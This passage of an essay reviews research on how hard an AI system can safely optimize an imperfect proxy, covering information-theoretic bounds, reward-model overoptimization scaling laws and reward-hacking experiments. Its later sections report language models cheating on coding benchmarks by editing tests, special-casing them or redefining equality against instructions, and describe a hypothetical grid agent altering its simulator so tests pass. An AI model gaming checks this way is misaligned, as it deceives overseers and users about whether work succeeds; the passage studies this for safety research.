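Cohen and colleagues say that their approach leads to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not to the best possible performance. Some people would accept that limit. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, proposes using mildly optimizing systems for alignment research, to help solve the problem before anyone builds a stronger system. Yudkowsky doubts that a system weak enough to be safe in this way could do important work.

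Much of this disagreement is about how the work is divided into steps. If one attempt in a million by a good researcher would solve a problem, finding the solution in one step takes about 20 bits of optimization. In the earlier worst case, 20 bits required a boundary that missed only about 1 catastrophic plan in a billion. The system also needs a way to score research. If it uses reviewers' approval, flawed arguments can crowd out real solutions, as cheats did in the harder version of the outage problem.

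Gillen's position is stronger if the problem breaks into pieces that competent researchers often get right. Each piece then needs only a few bits of selection, and the system's advantage comes from speed and numbers. A thousand imitators working day and night exert no optimization beyond their base distribution. The plan still depends on people being able to check the pieces and fit them together, and picking the best of a thousand answers with an unreliable check adds 8.6 bits of selection. Yudkowsky's doubt is strongest for problems that need an idea researchers hardly ever have.

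Capping one system's search also does not limit the search done by other systems. Suppose 1 in 1,000 engineers' plans puts a commercial optimization program in control of the grid, and those plans have the best forecasts. A quantilizer at 10 bits can then choose one every time. Its guarantee depends on how harmless such programs are when engineers install them, which is little evidence about a far more capable program that the AI might write. The operator could add "do not build another optimizer" to the boundary, but that would also rule out route planners and spreadsheet solvers. Satisficers and systems that stop early have no guarantee against this problem. Anyone with a copy of the model and the proxy can also run the search again without the cap.

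The operator may also remove the cap gradually. Every extra bit improves the forecasts, and the plans from the last setting will usually have caused no trouble. In the earlier example, one plan in a million is catastrophic and the forecaster has never been tested on such plans. Suppose the operator carries out 100 plans at each setting before loosening the cap.

| Selection (bits) | Share of catastrophic plans | Chance that all 100 plans are harmless |
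|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 1 in 8,500 | 99% |
| 15 | 1 in 350 | 75% |
| 21.5 | 1 in 7 | less than 1 in a million |

An operator who judged each step by the record of the one before would most likely reach the last row with a clean record.

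## How much information a maximizer's target must carry

An operator who removes the cap has to rely on the target alone. Yudkowsky holds that such a target must be as long as an entire human morality, but he gives no figure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy derive a minimum in bits in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026. They conclude that a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, because a safe objective would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people value. The minimum follows from their assumptions, but nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether it is prohibitive.

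### Two baselines and a threshold

In the model, an outcome is everything the agent will ever observe. For a coding agent, for instance, this includes every future prompt, test log and usage record. Each outcome has a true value of at most 1. The environment determines how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. The designer supplies a proxy that also scores outcomes. The agent knows the environment exactly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

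Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy compare this agent with two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the performance of the best policy someone could choose without knowing the environment or true value. The primordial value, V̄, is the performance of an agent that knows the environment exactly but maximizes a reward with no information about true value. On the grid, V₀ is roughly what the operator gets by carrying on as before, and V̄ is what the operator gets from an AI that knows the grid exactly but maximizes something arbitrary, such as the number of meters with a serial number ending in 7.

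They assume that V̄ is lower than V₀ and place a safety threshold, V†, between the two. A target is catastrophic if the agent's average performance with it falls below V†. Simple or random behaviour is safe in this model, so the danger comes from competence. In one of their examples, an agent meant to reduce outages notices that protective shutdowns count as outages. It loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, leaving the grid at serious risk of a blackout. The designer could patch the objective to rule this out, but there are too many such failures to list beforehand.

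### Why the bits multiply

Write r* for true value and r̂ for the proxy. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's performance reaches V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × KL(Bern(V†)‖Bern(b)).

The left side is the mutual information between proxy and true value, the average number of bits by which the proxy reduces uncertainty about what people value. A designer who conveys the proxy in a fixed-length message needs at least that many bits. A variable-length message would save only a few dozen bits out of millions.

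On the right, a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might be real. Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p, so the KL factor measures how far the designer must raise the chance of a good result, from b to V†. The baseline b is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of true value under the arbitrary maximizer. The proof needs this added term only if outcomes can have negative value. The figures here are for values of at least 0, so they take b to be V̄.

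A toy case shows where the product comes from. Suppose each outcome has probability 0.001 of being safe and worth 1, and is otherwise worth 0. Each outcome also has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy model attainability by randomly assigning the outcomes to groups, a million in this case, and then drawing one group. Only the outcomes in that group are attainable.

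The agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy score in the attainable group. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so the top-scoring outcome needs to be safe in every group. If the proxy contains no information, the top-scoring outcome in any group is safe one time in 1,000. To reach a performance of 0.5, the top-scoring outcome must be safe in half the groups.

Pointing to a safe outcome in one group takes about 10 bits, because one outcome in 1,000 is safe. Doing this in only half the groups takes an average of about 5 bits per group, minus 1 bit because it doesn't matter which half, or more precisely 3.98 bits. Since the groups are independent, information about one doesn't help with another, so the total for the million groups is 3.98 million bits. Specifying some groups more accurately than others doesn't lower this total.

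The same number also measures the search needed to find a good list. A random list of a million favourites has about a 1 in 2³'⁹⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ chance of being half safe, so finding such a list takes about 4 million bits of optimization. The designer has to do this search beforehand, when writing the target.

Ordinary behaviour can still be mostly safe in this world. In the toy case, each safe policy leads to a different attainable safe outcome, and each unsafe policy to a different attainable unsafe one. If 90 per cent of policies are safe, a policy picked at random is usually safe, although only one outcome in 1,000 is. The agent does not benefit from this because it chooses by the outcome's score, regardless of how common each kind of policy is.

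### The bound in numbers

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy speak of millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent. The figures below are far smaller. They come from the paper's formula but do not appear in the paper, and they all assume an attainability of one in a million.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Required performance | Bits per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.98 | 4.0 million bits (0.5 megabytes) |
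| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 530,000 bits (66 kilobytes) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.94 | 9.9 million bits (1.2 megabytes) |
| 1 in 2 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 990,000 bits (124 kilobytes) |
| 99 in 100 | 0.999 | 0.0097 | 9,700 bits (1.2 kilobytes) |

Four million bits is half a megabyte, about the size of a novel in plain text. A person answering a yes-or-no question conveys at most one bit. At one question a minute, supplying 4 million bits would take one person about 33 years of full-time work, which a large company could easily pay for.

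Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the total by a factor of about 7.5. The attainability factor doesn't change, because the designer still has to prepare for a million groups, though less well for each.

This is an odd way to represent a thin boundary, though. If every outcome is worth either 0 or 1, a performance of 0.1 means that nine attempts in ten end badly. Even if values were graded, and 0.1 meant a poor but survivable result, the bound couldn't distinguish a reliable 0.1 from a one in ten chance of perfection. Representing a thin boundary means counting more outcomes as acceptable and then requiring near certainty of reaching one, as in the last two rows. If 99 in 100 outcomes were acceptable, even a full maximizer's target might need only about a page of text. Someone who expects an arbitrary maximizer to take control away from people would put the acceptable share close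 to zero, in which case the boundary barely reduces the information needed.

The two factors also grow at different rates. If safe outcomes become a thousand times rarer, the total at a threshold of 0.5 rises only from 4 million bits to 9 million, because it depends on the logarithm of rarity. If attainability falls by a factor of a thousand, the total rises by the same factor, to 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Another thousandfold fall raises it to half a terabyte.

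The paper bases its much larger figure on the terabytes it might take to specify a single outcome and the millions or billions of outcomes a contingency plan might have to list. But the KL factor measures the bits needed to identify some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, identifying one takes about 10 bits, whether its full description fills a page or a terabyte. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than 1 in 2^(16 trillion).

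Long outcomes could be that unlikely to be safe. If each hour of an arbitrary outcome has an even chance of containing a disaster, a year has a 1 in 2⁸⁷⁶⁰ chance of being safe, and the total is 4.4 billion bits, or about 550 megabytes. But a rule about a single hour would then cover all 8,760 hours, and the theorem excludes rules of this kind.

### Outcomes that resemble one another

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about another, even if the two differ only in whether one street lamp flickers. An exact outcome also includes every chance event, and 40 fair coin flips are enough to push the attainability of each outcome below one in a trillion. The multiplier can therefore be astronomically large for reasons unrelated to value. But independence is least plausible for outcomes that differ only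 in their coin flips.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy answer this with Theorem 2, which divides the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The agent knows the division, so anything it learns about one outcome's value applies to the whole cell. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, meaning the highest probability with which an informed agent could land in that cell.

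They argue that this needn't reduce the total much. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is exactly as attainable as each of its members, and the multiplier remains in the millions or billions. They call this uniformity within cells an extreme form of the natural assumption that similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

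Their conclusion depends heavily on that extreme form. If each outcome in a cell has the same probability of being attainable, independently of the others, a large cell almost always contains one that the agent can reach. The table, a new calculation from Theorem 2, shows the minimum for a threshold of 0.5 when one cell in 1,000 is safe and each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million.

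| Outcomes in each cell | Minimum if attainable all together | Minimum if attainable independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 million bits | 4.0 million bits |
| 1,000 | 4.0 million bits | about 4,000 bits |
| 1 million | 4.0 million bits | 6.3 bits |
| 10 million | 4.0 million bits | 4.0 bits |

Real cells fall somewhere between these columns. The cell in which every village stays supplied through the winter is close to the right-hand column, because an operator could reach it by repairing lines, installing batteries or running generators, and the failure of one route doesn't rule out the others. A cell that depends on a single invention is closer to the left. Because the formula uses the most attainable cell, one cell that the agent can nearly always reach is enough to remove the multiplier. "Leave the grid as it is" might be such a cell. A target that points to it could be short and safe,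 but it would be nearly useless.

Theorem 2 still treats the values of different cells as independent, so no general principle can cover several cells at once. In the earlier model with three features, two floors were nearly enough because the model already fixed how value depends on each feature.

More generally, a proxy never needs to carry more information than it takes to describe true value, given what the agent already knows. Suppose people's values vary in 10,000 respects, each with 1,000 possible settings. About 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes, would then describe them completely, however unattainable any single outcome might be. The theorems avoid this ceiling by giving every outcome or cell its own value, like a table with no pattern. Yudkowsky's growing list of patches resembles such a table. But anyone who accepts, as he does, that human morality has a finite description has to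 ask how long that description is before concluding that no safe target is feasible.

### A target fixed in advance, and an agent that maximizes it

The designer has to prepare for a million groups only because the proxy must be finished before anyone knows which group is attainable. In the toy case, a designer who could wait to find out would need 4 bits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy acknowledge that fixing the target up front is clearly not best, and they suggest online learning of preferences as one possible way to reduce the information the designer needs.

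Both theorems also assume that what people value is independent of which outcomes agents can attain. If people have mostly come to value things within reach, such as warmth and company, the most valuable outcomes will tend to be attainable, and a contingency plan can be shorter.

The most important assumption for the operator is that the agent is a full maximizer with perfect knowledge of its environment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system's parameters, so the system does not explicitly optimize an objective when people use it. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did, and Marklund and his coauthors leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to later work. In their abstract, they nonetheless apply the results to any objective that modern industrial development produces. This is reasonable for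 the objectives, since the bound holds whether a person writes the proxy or a network learns it, but it does not establish that the systems trained on those objectives are catastrophic.

### Some search beats none

Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, is about limited search. The system starts with equal probability on each of the best uninformed policies. It then optimizes a proxy under a KL penalty, which reweights the policies by exp(λ × expected proxy score). A larger λ means a harder search, and λ = 0 means no search. If the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, then for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with at most that much information about true value, and some λ above 0, with which the system does better than V₀.

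Suppose two repair schedules look equally good in advance, but one will turn out to be worth 0.8 and the other 0.4, so V₀ is 0.6. A proxy that equals one tenth of true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 carries about 0.0006 bits of information about which schedule is better. With this proxy, the system's expected performance at λ = 0.1 is 0.6004. The proof works the same way. As λ rises from 0, performance at first improves at a rate equal to the proxy's scaling (here 0.1) times the average variance in true value among the starting policies (here 0.04), neither of which can be negative.

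The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain can become, how far λ can safely rise with a better proxy, or how quickly performance falls once λ is too high. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The proof uses a proxy whose errors are pure noise, while the operator's outage figure has systematic errors. If many starting policies remove customers from the register, and these have the best forecasts, even the first increase in λ makes things worse.

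The theorems therefore cover the two extremes of optimization strength. A system that does no search needs no information about true value to stay above V†, and one with unlimited search over every policy needs at least the amount in Theorem 1. The earlier results give rates for strengths in between, but these rates are for a proxy's accuracy, not its length. In the worst case, for example, the miss rate must halve with each additional bit of selection.

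### Information about the wrong plans

A target can carry more information than the minimum in Theorem 1 and still be catastrophic. For example, a reward model may contain a vast amount of information about ordinary plans but none about the plan a maximizer will pick.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) relate a reward model's average error on the data distribution to the regret of a policy that maximizes the learned reward. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They call it error-regret mismatch when the error is low but the regret is high.

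Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the plans that people rate removes customers from the register. The reward model scores those plans at 1 when they are worth 0, and makes no other mistake. Its average error is 0.00001. A test on 10,000 fresh plans has a 90 per cent chance of including none of them, so the model would probably get a perfect result. If no other plan scores as high, a maximizer always picks one of these plans.

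Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the environment and the data distribution are fixed and the data cover every situation. But the required error shrinks in proportion to the rarest situation's share of the data, which is at most one in a million when there are a million kinds of situation. They also prove that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret despite an error that low, and that similar problems remain when training keeps the policy close to a base policy.

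These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce it. They still undermine a natural way to check whether a target carries enough information, by testing it on more of the plans people already make.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

So far the designer has been one person who knows what to value. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers a group of N people and AIs who have to agree on what to value. There are M objectives, and each assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The members start with different beliefs about the state and update them by exchanging messages. They agree once, with high probability, every pair's expected values for every objective differ by at most ε.

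Nayebi proves that in some cases, N parties cannot agree on M objectives to within ε using fewer than M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, up to a constant factor, whatever method of communication they use. With the constant set to 1, two parties who want to agree to within 1 per cent need about 130 bits for 5 objectives and 27 million bits for a million objectives. Greater precision requires relatively little extra communication, because halving ε adds only a few bits per objective.

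In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, an informal summary of this work, Nayebi calls the number of objectives the more fundamental bottleneck. People mostly need AIs to agree with them and don't much care whether the AIs agree with one another, so in practice the communication required may grow with N instead of N².

The minimum also depends on the number of states, D, for a narrower class of methods in which each bit of a message can change the likelihoods by only a limited factor and the members first establish shared starting beliefs. It is then about M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the members' beliefs were at the start. A grid with 20 switches has about a million states, so if ν is 0.1, Dν is about 100,000, while log(1/ε) is about 7 at a precision of 1 per cent.

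Members with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples, can do far worse. Nayebi constructs a case in which the number of samples they need is exponential in the number of states, D, and concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is inevitable somewhere in a large state space. The beliefs in this case differ by only about e⁻ᴰ, on an extremely rare state. If ordinary behaviour almost never leads to that state, the disagreement matters only once a search makes the state likely, which takes about 1.44 bits of optimization per state, or 144 bits for 100 states. The result is therefore a much more serious warning about maximizers than about a system limited to 10 bits.

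Nayebi also calculates that two such members with very loose tolerances could need more steps to agree than there are atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper bound for one particular method, so agreement might not require that many.

None of Nayebi's bounds depends on optimization strength. Agreeing on a million objectives takes as much work when the AI is a weak planner as when it is a full maximizer. The bounds still support a thin boundary, though in a different way from the theorems of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, because the work grows in proportion to the number of objectives and a short list therefore takes less of it.

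Nayebi recommends such a list, built around corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it and switch it off. The AI has five separate scores, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off-switch, being truthful, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Because the task comes last, no gain on it can make up for a loss on any of the other four. A commenter asked to add "don't kill all the humans" to the list. Nayebi replied that the score for avoiding irreversible effects already covers it, because killing everyone would remove many future chances to intervene.

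Another commenter objected that a system that maximizes strictly ranked expected scores will in practice optimize only the top one, because the lower scores matter only when the top score is exactly tied, which almost never happens in an uncertain world. Nayebi answered that the four safety scores each test a single step, such as whether the AI has waited for approval, and don't depend on long forecasts. The commenter accepted this for the formal model but doubted that anyone could get a real AI to be so short-sighted about those scores.

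A short list also doesn't reduce the number of states, because the test for irreversible effects has to give the right answer in every state the system might bring about. Nayebi advises concentrating on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety and testing those thoroughly. In the grid example, somebody has to recognize that the customer register needs testing before the search reaches it.

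## What experiments show about accuracy and optimization strength

The rates so far come from theorems and invented power grids. People who train language models can measure something close to these rates, because they routinely optimize learned scores and can examine the outputs. But finding the point where a proxy stops tracking true value takes a great many judgements of true value, and human judgements are slow and expensive.

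### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the cost of human labels with a method that later experiments have borrowed. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the measure of how good an answer was. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to ordinary written instructions, always preferring the answer it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these preferences and served as proxies. The team then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored the results.

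They optimized with best-of-n sampling, using up to 60,000 answers per question, and with reinforcement learning, which adjusted the language model step by step to produce answers with higher proxy scores. On the gold scale, the original model averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With both methods, the average gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, in nats, of the optimized model from the original. The gold score R is then

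R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Their values depend on the method and on the reward model. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values of d into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

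| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score back to 0 at | 4 times the peak's KL divergence | about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence |

(The paper's plot of predicted peak scores for best-of-n carries the label α/2β, which is the position of the peak and not its height.)

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, a divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats.

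The paper shows the fitted values of α and β only in plots, so these numbers are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws and gains 1 standard deviation of gold score. If a better reward model halves β, the peak moves to 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws and gain 2 standard deviations. Halving β therefore quadruples the divergence at the peak but only doubles the gain in gold score. In reinforcement learning, the peak's position is even more sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to 20.

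In the experiment, β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in size. With larger reward models, the true reward therefore peaked at a higher value and after more optimization. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size.

More data also delayed the fall and raised the gold score, but the trend was less clean. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. On a standard measure of prediction error, where guessing scores 0.693, training on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. These reward models lacked information about preferences, which longer training on the same comparisons didn't supply.

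Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since Gaussian noise in the proxy would only have slowed the rise.

The size of the language model mattered less than expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This fits the earlier suggestion that a designer can improve the base distribution without making the proxy fail any sooner. The evidence is thin because it covers only two sizes.

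They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so knowing a safe KL budget for one method helps little in setting one for the other. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made the gold score settle earlier, much as early stopping would, and did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence. They warn that this last result may depend on the settings of their training algorithm.

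They also calculated the effect of people supplying fresh comparisons during training. If training has k rounds, each with a new reward model, and if α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, then α + β log k replaces α. By the formula for the peak, the best distance and the highest gold score both become k times as large. Since divergence is the square of distance, four rounds would allow sixteen times the divergence. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. But it agrees with Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's suggestion that a target needs less information if people can add to it later.

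### What the curve misses about catastrophe

This is the closest thing to a measured curve of how accurate a proxy must be for a search of a given strength. But it measures average quality, which rare disasters barely change. Suppose one answer in a million is disastrous and the gold model scores it 10 standard deviations below the mean. If optimization makes such answers 1,000 times as common, the average falls by about 0.01 standard deviations, too little to notice on the curve. The chance of disaster per answer would then be 1 in 1,000, far higher than the grid operator would accept.

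Averages also hide sudden changes in individual cases. One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was back up to 0.55. The average curve is smooth only because it combines many such jumps, so an operator carrying out a single plan can't count on the result following it.

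The gold model is also a poor stand-in for human values when it comes to catastrophes. It belongs to the same family of networks as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, for example when raters prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked. The formulas imply unlimited losses if optimization continues forever, but the best-of-n experiment stopped at 10 nats, or about 14 bits.

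### How many comparisons a stronger search needs

The missing formula for data came four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how many comparisons it takes to make a given KL budget worth using. Their model resembles that of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, except that the gold rewards of the possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a share p of all responses relevant. The designer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing which prompt will come up. However the designer uses them, a system that stays within K nats of its base policy can raise the average gold reward by at most

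σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula contains two ceilings, and the lower one sets the limit. The ceiling from K exists because a system that stays close to its base policy can't concentrate much on the best responses. The ceiling from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The system has no information about the others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

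The table applies the formula with σ = 1 and p = 0.01. The last column gives the number of comparisons at which the two ceilings are equal. With fewer comparisons, the data limit the gain before the budget does.

| KL budget (nats) | In bits | Largest possible gain | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 7,400 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 4.5 | 1.1 million |
| 20 | 28.9 | 6.3 | 24 billion |

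Raising the divergence from 5 nats to 20 at most doubles the gain and takes over 3 million times as many comparisons. The number required doubles with each extra bit of divergence, just as the boundary's miss rate had to halve with each bit in the worst case for a quantilizer. The number may grow faster, because the method Aouad and colleagues use to show that the ceiling is roughly reachable compares every pair in a fixed set of responses, so each extra bit quadruples the number of comparisons.

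The experiments tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). Best-of-n was run on each proxy with up to 8,192 draws (11.6 bits) on 128 new prompts, and the highest average gold gain was recorded. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The peak therefore grows very slowly with more comparisons, since √(log M) rises by only 40 per cent when M goes from 600 to 300,000.

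The exact form of the curve is less certain. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, and for the smallest proxy the two curves were statistically indistinguishable. Random errors that changed about a third of the labels lowered the fit to between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent. Nobody has yet repeated the test with human judgements or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning; the paper lists both as next steps.

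The theorem's main limitation for finding a catastrophe boundary is that it gives the knowledge needed to make a stronger search worthwhile, but not the knowledge needed to make it safe. In the model, a designer who uses the comparisons perfectly never loses by searching harder, because the system scores a response as average when it has no information about it. Real reward models often give high scores to responses unlike any in their training data, and the disasters would come from these responses.

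### Optimization in later training methods

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the language model on the comparisons directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to them, using GPT-4's verdicts on the answers in place of a gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but about the same error as a quadratic in d. Correcting for answer length, which these models tend to exploit, didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

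A hand-written score can fail more completely. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward counted words, legal jargon and case citations, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. They kept a KL penalty throughout training, and tested the model on 320 new questions before and after.

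| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped answering. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the reward kept increasing with length beyond that, so responses grew until they reached the limit and left no room for the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer, and suggest testing it again with a higher limit. The improvement in the third row is based on about 35 answers, and a smaller test gave a result in the opposite direction.

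The result looks like a small-scale version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. The answer was left out of the reward and competed with rewarded words for the same 256 tokens, and optimization reduced it almost to its minimum. Requiring every response to contain a formatted answer would have closed this particular gap without specifying what makes legal reasoning good. The experiment is weaker evidence about approximate knowledge of value, because its reward contained almost no such knowledge.

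The choice of gold measure can also hide a collapse. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. By the table's figures, the average reward fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, while the share of correct answers fell by 43 percentage points.

The same kind of failure can arise without any training. Wahi's September 2026 comparison of training, selection and prompt revision draws on analysis and published cases and includes no new experiments on language models. In best-of-n, the number of draws limits the divergence from the base model. Limiting a prompt's length doesn't limit divergence in the same way, since one added line may greatly change a model's behaviour and a long addition may leave it unchanged. A revised prompt also affects every later task, whereas a bad selection affects only one output.

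Wahi mentions a production case in which corrupted labels led an optimization process to remove correct compliance rules. A grid operator that puts its list of forbidden outcomes in the system's prompt would have to prevent whatever process revises the prompt from changing that list.

### Whether more capable systems break more rules

In these experiments the researchers controlled how hard the system searched, while other evidence compares systems of different ability. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect exploitation to escalate as models improve, from padding answers with words that raters like to tampering with the tests and tools used for scoring.

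The early evidence for a link with capability comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each reward and varied the agents' ability, mainly by making the network 100 to 10,000 times larger, but also by changing the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

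With five of the nine rewards, true reward fell as the agents improved. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly at a particular network size. In one of these four, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, so the other cars drove faster but its passengers never reached their destination. An operator who extrapolated from the small networks would have expected a slightly better driver.

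Higher capability wasn't always harmful. In Riverraid, larger networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible did better on both that reward and the game's real score. Some of the harm is also a matter of judgement. With the pandemic reward, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes a political penalty for acting before the public sees a reason to.

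*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) offered a more current test, using language models that write code. It took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written specification. A model that follows the specification fails these tests, so every pass counts as cheating. The instructions told models to put the specification first, to stop and report flawed tests, and not to modify the tests.

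GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks from a set of realistic software projects, where a single test had been changed to be wrong. It cheated on 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles with the same kind of change. More capable models generally cheated more on the software projects, but Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

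The instruction not to modify the tests was a weak barrier, and the models got past it in different ways. When the Claude models cheated on tasks with two contradictory tests, they mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 also wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined what it means for two values to be equal. Making the test files read-only therefore greatly reduced cheating by Opus 4.1, but it left these other methods open. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but somewhat lowered honest performance.

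Zhong and colleagues also changed the wording of the instructions and the options open to the model. These changes sometimes had a far larger effect than the choice of model.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest to strictest instructions, puzzles | GPT-5 | over 85% | 1% |
| Loosest to strictest instructions, puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and call a person, software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
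| Option to stop and call a person, software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop made much less difference to Opus 4.1. This option gives the model something acceptable to do when no plan passes, as when the grid operator's AI leaves the grid as it is. A few words can have a large effect, which suggests that some cheating comes from uncertainty about what the user wants, and a better description could fix that. But a boundary that works for one model may do little for another.

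One of their comparisons holds the model fixed and strengthens the search by letting the model submit up to ten attempts and telling it which tests failed. Averaged over all the models, this raised honest success on the original software tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, and raised cheating on the impossible versions slightly more, from 33 to 38 per cent.

### Evaluations of frontier models in 2026

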